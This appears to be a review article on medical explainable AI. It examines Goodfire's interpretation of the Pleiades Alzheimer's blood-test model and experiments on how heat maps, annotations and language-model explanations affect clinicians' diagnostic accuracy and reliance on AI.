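The ranking in step 4 reduces differences between laboratories. If every fragment in one batch of samples came out five letters shorter, the order of the regions by average length would stay the same.

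Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Length had a record in cancer, where DNA from tumours tends to be shorter. It also has a biological meaning, because DNA in cells is wound around proteins. As *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains, about 147 letters wrap around each protein core and another 20 or so attach beside it, so fragments in blood are most often about 167 letters long. Goodfire found that Pleiades' embeddings form a U-shaped curve as length increases, with something unusual near these two values. (The text describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so this is weak support.)

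Switching off the nine features, as Ahsan and Wallace did with a latent associated with race, would be better evidence than gradients that Pleiades depends on them. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for customers, Goodfire says the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no results.

### The test on 25 new people

The independent test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the Oxford group mainly in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories handled the blood. Goodfire also built simple classifiers on other properties of the fragments, including estimates of which cell types they came from.

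| Input to the simple classifier | AUROC on OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the result for fragment length is compatible with anything from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. Its interval overlaps with methylation's, and Goodfire reports no direct test of the difference. Length looks like the best single signal, but a larger study could easily change the ranking.

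The final classifier did no better than chance on a data set for Parkinson's disease (0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. That may be right, but a classifier that relied on some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on the Parkinson's data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease. For example, leaving patients' blood in the clinic longer than the controls' blood could alter the fragments, and length would then play the same role as the chest drain. Ranking the regions would not remove this effect if it were stronger in some regions than in others.

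### Whether the short model explains the long one

At 16 bits per weight, Pleiades takes up about 112 billion bits. The length classifier's eleven coefficients and intercept take up 192 bits, and specifying which 11 of the 2,478 measures to use takes about another 100. Even with the definitions of the regions and measures added, the classifier's description is far shorter than that of Pleiades.

Goodfire and Prima Mente did not use algorithmic information theory. In Rao's use of the theory, an explanation's error is the difference between its outputs and the model's outputs for the same patients. Goodfire compares the simple classifier with the diagnoses but does not report how often it agrees with Pleiades, so this error is unknown. Goodfire also appears to have trained the classifier on the diagnoses. If so, the classifier is a new diagnostic rule inspired by Pleiades, and it may reach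 its answers differently from the model.

Goodfire doesn't give Pleiades' own AUROC either. The newsletter Decoding Bio reports 0.82 from the original preprint in *BioByte 146*, but without the cohort or a confidence interval, so we cannot tell how much accuracy the short version loses. (The trade magazine GEN reports an 89% "success rate", but this covers Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease together and is not an AUROC.) Even equal AUROCs would not establish that the short version explains Pleiades, as the two classifiers of autism scans showed.

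Goodfire could make the missing comparison with little effort by running both models on the 25 OPTIMA participants and publishing the pairs of scores. If the scores rose and fell together, including in the cases that Pleiades gets wrong, the eleven measures would be a good approximation of the large model. Goodfire presents the work mainly as "hypothesis triage", a way to choose which biological signals to test next, and close agreement is less important for that purpose.

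Both companies have a commercial interest in the finding. Prima Mente is developing the blood test, and Goodfire presents the project as a customer's success story. A limited search found no independent replication. Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way and that a publication would follow. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, covers DNA fragments in blood, but its abstract does not mention Alzheimer's disease. According to GEN, SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, also uses Pleiades. If that study records fragment lengths, researchers could use it to test the eleven measures on far more than 25 people.

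## What clinicians did with explanations

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Their *JAMA* paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Later experiments with other explanations, tasks and users have had mixed results. In several, the model's prediction helped clinicians but the explanation added little.

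### Heat maps from a biased model

The participants reviewed nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input and served as a baseline, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. 226 participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with explanations, which were heat maps of the X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

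Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, in these patients.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
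|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

From a baseline accuracy of 73%, the biased models reduced the number of correct judgements clinicians made by about 15%, and the heat maps recovered at most a fifth of that loss. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious maps and ignore the predictions, but the maps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

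The map shows only a location, so a doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is responding to low bone density, that low bone density is a sign of old age, and that the model treats old age as evidence of pneumonia. A sentence such as "the score would be low if this patient were 60" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this kind of explanation.

The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey instead of treating patients. Each saw only six AI-assisted cases, so they had little chance to learn how the models behaved.

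### Correct advice that doctors reject

A clinician can also go wrong by ignoring a model that is right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from images, therefore measures appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is better than the clinician and disregarding it when it is worse. Under-reliance means not following better advice, and over-reliance means following worse advice.

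Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, studied both errors with 125 participants from ten countries. They looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The preprint evidently describes the same experiment that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the journal version and reports that 50 participants were radiologists, 75 were less experienced readers, and the AI's advice was correct for 80% of the scans.

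When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader with an accuracy of 80%, this would mean a rise to about 88%. The odds ratio combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. It also excludes scans with wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues provide better evidence for the annotations. They report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. Readers were 1.8 seconds faster with correct annotated advice than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

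Annotations may have helped here because a doctor can check them. If a mark points to a bleed, the doctor can look there for blood. This works even if the mark doesn't faithfully show what the network used. A highlighted bone on a chest X-ray doesn't help a doctor check a diagnosis of pneumonia in this way.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. That comparison depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. If the advice is correct for 80% of 50 scans, a reader has 40 chances to reject good advice and 10 to accept bad advice. Someone who rejects 10% of the good advice and accepts 30% of the bad makes four mistakes of under-reliance and three of over-reliance. If the advice were correct for only half the scans, the same rates would produce 2.5 mistakes of under-reliance and 7.5 of over-reliance. A hospital with a less accurate model could therefore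 find that over-reliance is the bigger problem.

The participants' mean age was 28.5 years, so many of them were probably early in their careers. Experienced radiologists may respond differently.

### Predictions with and without reasons

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment must compare a prediction accompanied by the explanation with the same prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes one such study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

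Explanations in words raise a further problem, because fluent text can sound convincing whether or not it is right. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Othman, writing in the Emirati newspaper *Al-Ittihad*, reports that laypeople became more accurate, but mainly by relying too heavily on the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

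The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they performed best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. Columbia DBMI adds that clinical training greatly weakened the persuasive effect but did not remove it.

People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Software could ask users for a diagnosis before showing the AI's explanation, which may reduce over-reliance. This would also make use of people's judgement on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts, where they did better than the AI.

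The form of a written explanation can also change the result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several forms with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. According to a summary of the results, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. So the physicians' result with skin images does not mean that all written explanations are harmful.

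RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that radiologists and other physicians may rely too much on AI when it marks a specific area of an X-ray. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which advice is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of breast images in which researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists read the images without AI, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings.

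Doctors could also change their decisions because an explanation is present, regardless of its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a control for this. In ten cases, the researchers made the explanation wrong by shuffling the features and their contributions to an insulin dose, without telling the clinicians. If shuffled explanations raised doctors' confidence as much as real ones, the increase could hardly be due to the content.

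### Satisfaction and accuracy

Researchers often ask users whether they like, trust or understand an explanation, but the answers can differ from how the explanation affects their decisions. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people saw counterfactual images or explanations from LIME or another attribution method. Counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, and none of these ratings measures diagnostic accuracy.

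*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research, mostly outside medicine, with mixed results. In one study, counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. Other work found that they improved understanding but did not always increase satisfaction.

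*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario study from November 2026, reports that physicians and patient proxies (people who stood in for patients) both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. These preferences are a reason to consider counterfactuals when talking to patients, but they do not show that patients would choose better treatments or that doctors would make fewer mistakes.

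Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare three kinds of explanation for a model's predictions. The model used vital signs and laboratory results to predict whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants rated statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five features they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation.

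| Average response | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature attribution scored highest on every measure, although the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant when participants gave overall ratings of each kind of explanation at the end. Brown and colleagues recommend feature attribution as the main form of explanation. But in all five cases, the model had flagged the patient as high-risk and an expert had checked that the patient looked high-risk. The participants never saw a false alarm, so the study could not show whether the extra trust would disappear when the model was wrong.

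One of the counterfactuals also shows how a satisfying explanation could be dangerous. According to it, the predicted risk would fall below the threshold if the patient had a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and *less* supplied oxygen. This correctly describes the model, which associates supplied oxygen with higher risk because patients who receive a lot of it are usually very ill. But a clinician who read the explanation as advice and turned down the oxygen could harm the patient. Carriero and colleagues' simulation had the same problem with insulin.

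Researchers can also mistake acceptance for benefit. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or the result alone. Higher acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. A persuasive explanation can make clinicians trust incorrect advice, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

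Conversely, Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, describes a controlled study in which 272 participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. The study compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing how well the AI had done on similar earlier cases helped, especially when it was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Wang draws lessons for physicians from this, though physicians may respond differently.

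### What clinicians want to know

Interviews suggest why technical explanations often add little. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed Dutch interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an output in their existing work and what to do next, and their needs varied by role. They also reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty, and explaining the model would not provide that support.

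In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians wanted more explanation for a difficult diagnosis than for a routine decision about beds. A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations most. Similarly, the less experienced readers in the CT study found annotated advice especially useful. But the skin study suggests a risk, because the people with the least medical knowledge were the easiest to mislead.

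A senior doctor in the same interviews preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". The doctor was judging plausibility, and a heat map over the lung would seem plausible even if the model had relied on the patient's age. Others said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider their own view, which is useful if the model is right.

Interviews with so few people cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that a hospital should find out what decision an explanation is meant to support before choosing a method.

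### Which mathematics clinicians have tested

Most of the explanations in these experiments, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, use fairly simple mathematics. The neurosurgeons' heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which reduces noise by averaging the model's gradients over slightly altered copies of the image. SmoothGrad is one remedy for unstable heat maps, but it did not significantly improve the neurosurgeons' accuracy.

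Brown and colleagues computed their attribution scores using integrated gradients along the usual straight path. Their baseline was a typical patient, the median of 100 training cases, instead of a black image. They did not test a curved path or another baseline, so the study does not show whether a different geometry would serve clinicians better.

Their counterfactuals came from a search that replaced as few of the patient's features as possible with values from other patients, until the risk fell below a threshold. The search requires no structural causal model. The closest test of a method that uses one is the CausalX-Net study with three neuroradiologists, but its causal graph left out the tumour.

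It is unclear whether anyone has tested topological explanations, or explanations based on a curved metric, with clinicians. Spannaus and colleagues' results on pathology reports and Amoroso and colleagues' results on brain data do not show what a doctor would do with the explanations.

Wang's result suggests a practical experiment for geometry, which is to show doctors how often a model was right about similar past patients. Suppose a model is right about 90% of all patients but only 24 of the 40 past patients most similar to the current one. A doctor who saw this 60% success rate might check the diagnosis more carefully. The rate depends on how similarity is measured. On the autism scans, switching between two distances changed most of the nearest neighbours. For a chest X-ray, a good distance would group untreated patients together and reveal that the model often misses a collapsed lung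 when the patient has no drain. A distance that ignored the drain could hide this weakness by mixing these patients with treated ones.

Researchers could first calculate the local success rate using several distance measures and check which version best predicts the model's errors on new patients. They could then give doctors the same predictions with the overall accuracy, with the local rate, or with neither. The outcome should be the number of correct decisions doctors make, counted separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

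### Explanations for developers, auditors and scientists

An explanation can benefit patients without appearing on a doctor's screen. If an auditor learns from an explanation that a pneumonia model relies on age, the hospital can reject the model before anyone uses it. Testing whether the same explanation improves a doctor's diagnosis would miss this benefit.

Auditors also have advantages that clinicians lack. A highlighted bone in one X-ray may look like a quirk, but an auditor can collect maps from hundreds of patients, notice that bones stand out mainly in those over 80, and compare false alarms by age. The auditor can then change an input and measure the effect, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. Dermatologists helped with the group's later audit by describing altered skin images, not by treating patients. Jabbour recommends validating models carefully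 to identify biased behaviour before they go into use.

Developers need explanations that help them repair a model, so they should check whether the model improves after a change and what else the change damages. Scientists use explanations to generate hypotheses. For example, Goodfire's finding about DNA fragments should be judged by whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's disease in new patients, even if no doctor reads an explanation of the Pleiades model.

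Auditors and researchers may need different methods from clinicians. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a comparison of four methods on images of lymph nodes. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, agreed most closely with pathologists' annotations, with an overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAP was the most faithful to the networks in a test that altered the images. The article suggests using Grad-CAM++ in daily work and SHAP for audits and research.

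A serious drawback of that division is that a map chosen because it resembles a pathologist's marks might not reveal when the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps at least contained that clue, though clinicians rarely used it. The comparison also involved only one collection of images and no pathologists reading cases, so it cannot show that the more plausible map would improve their diagnoses.

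The argument for auditors does not justify every explanation that companies sell to hospitals. According to Malcom and Smith, the US regulator, the FDA, asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. If that is the purpose of an explanation, it should be tested on clinicians, and a successful audit cannot replace that test.

Auditors can also misread a heat map or find a meaningless pattern in it. A study could test how well they use explanations by planting known shortcuts in some models and not in others. Half the auditors would receive explanations, and the other half would have the same amount of time to examine errors and subgroup results. The explanations would be worth using if they helped auditors find more of the shortcuts without raising more false alarms about the clean models.
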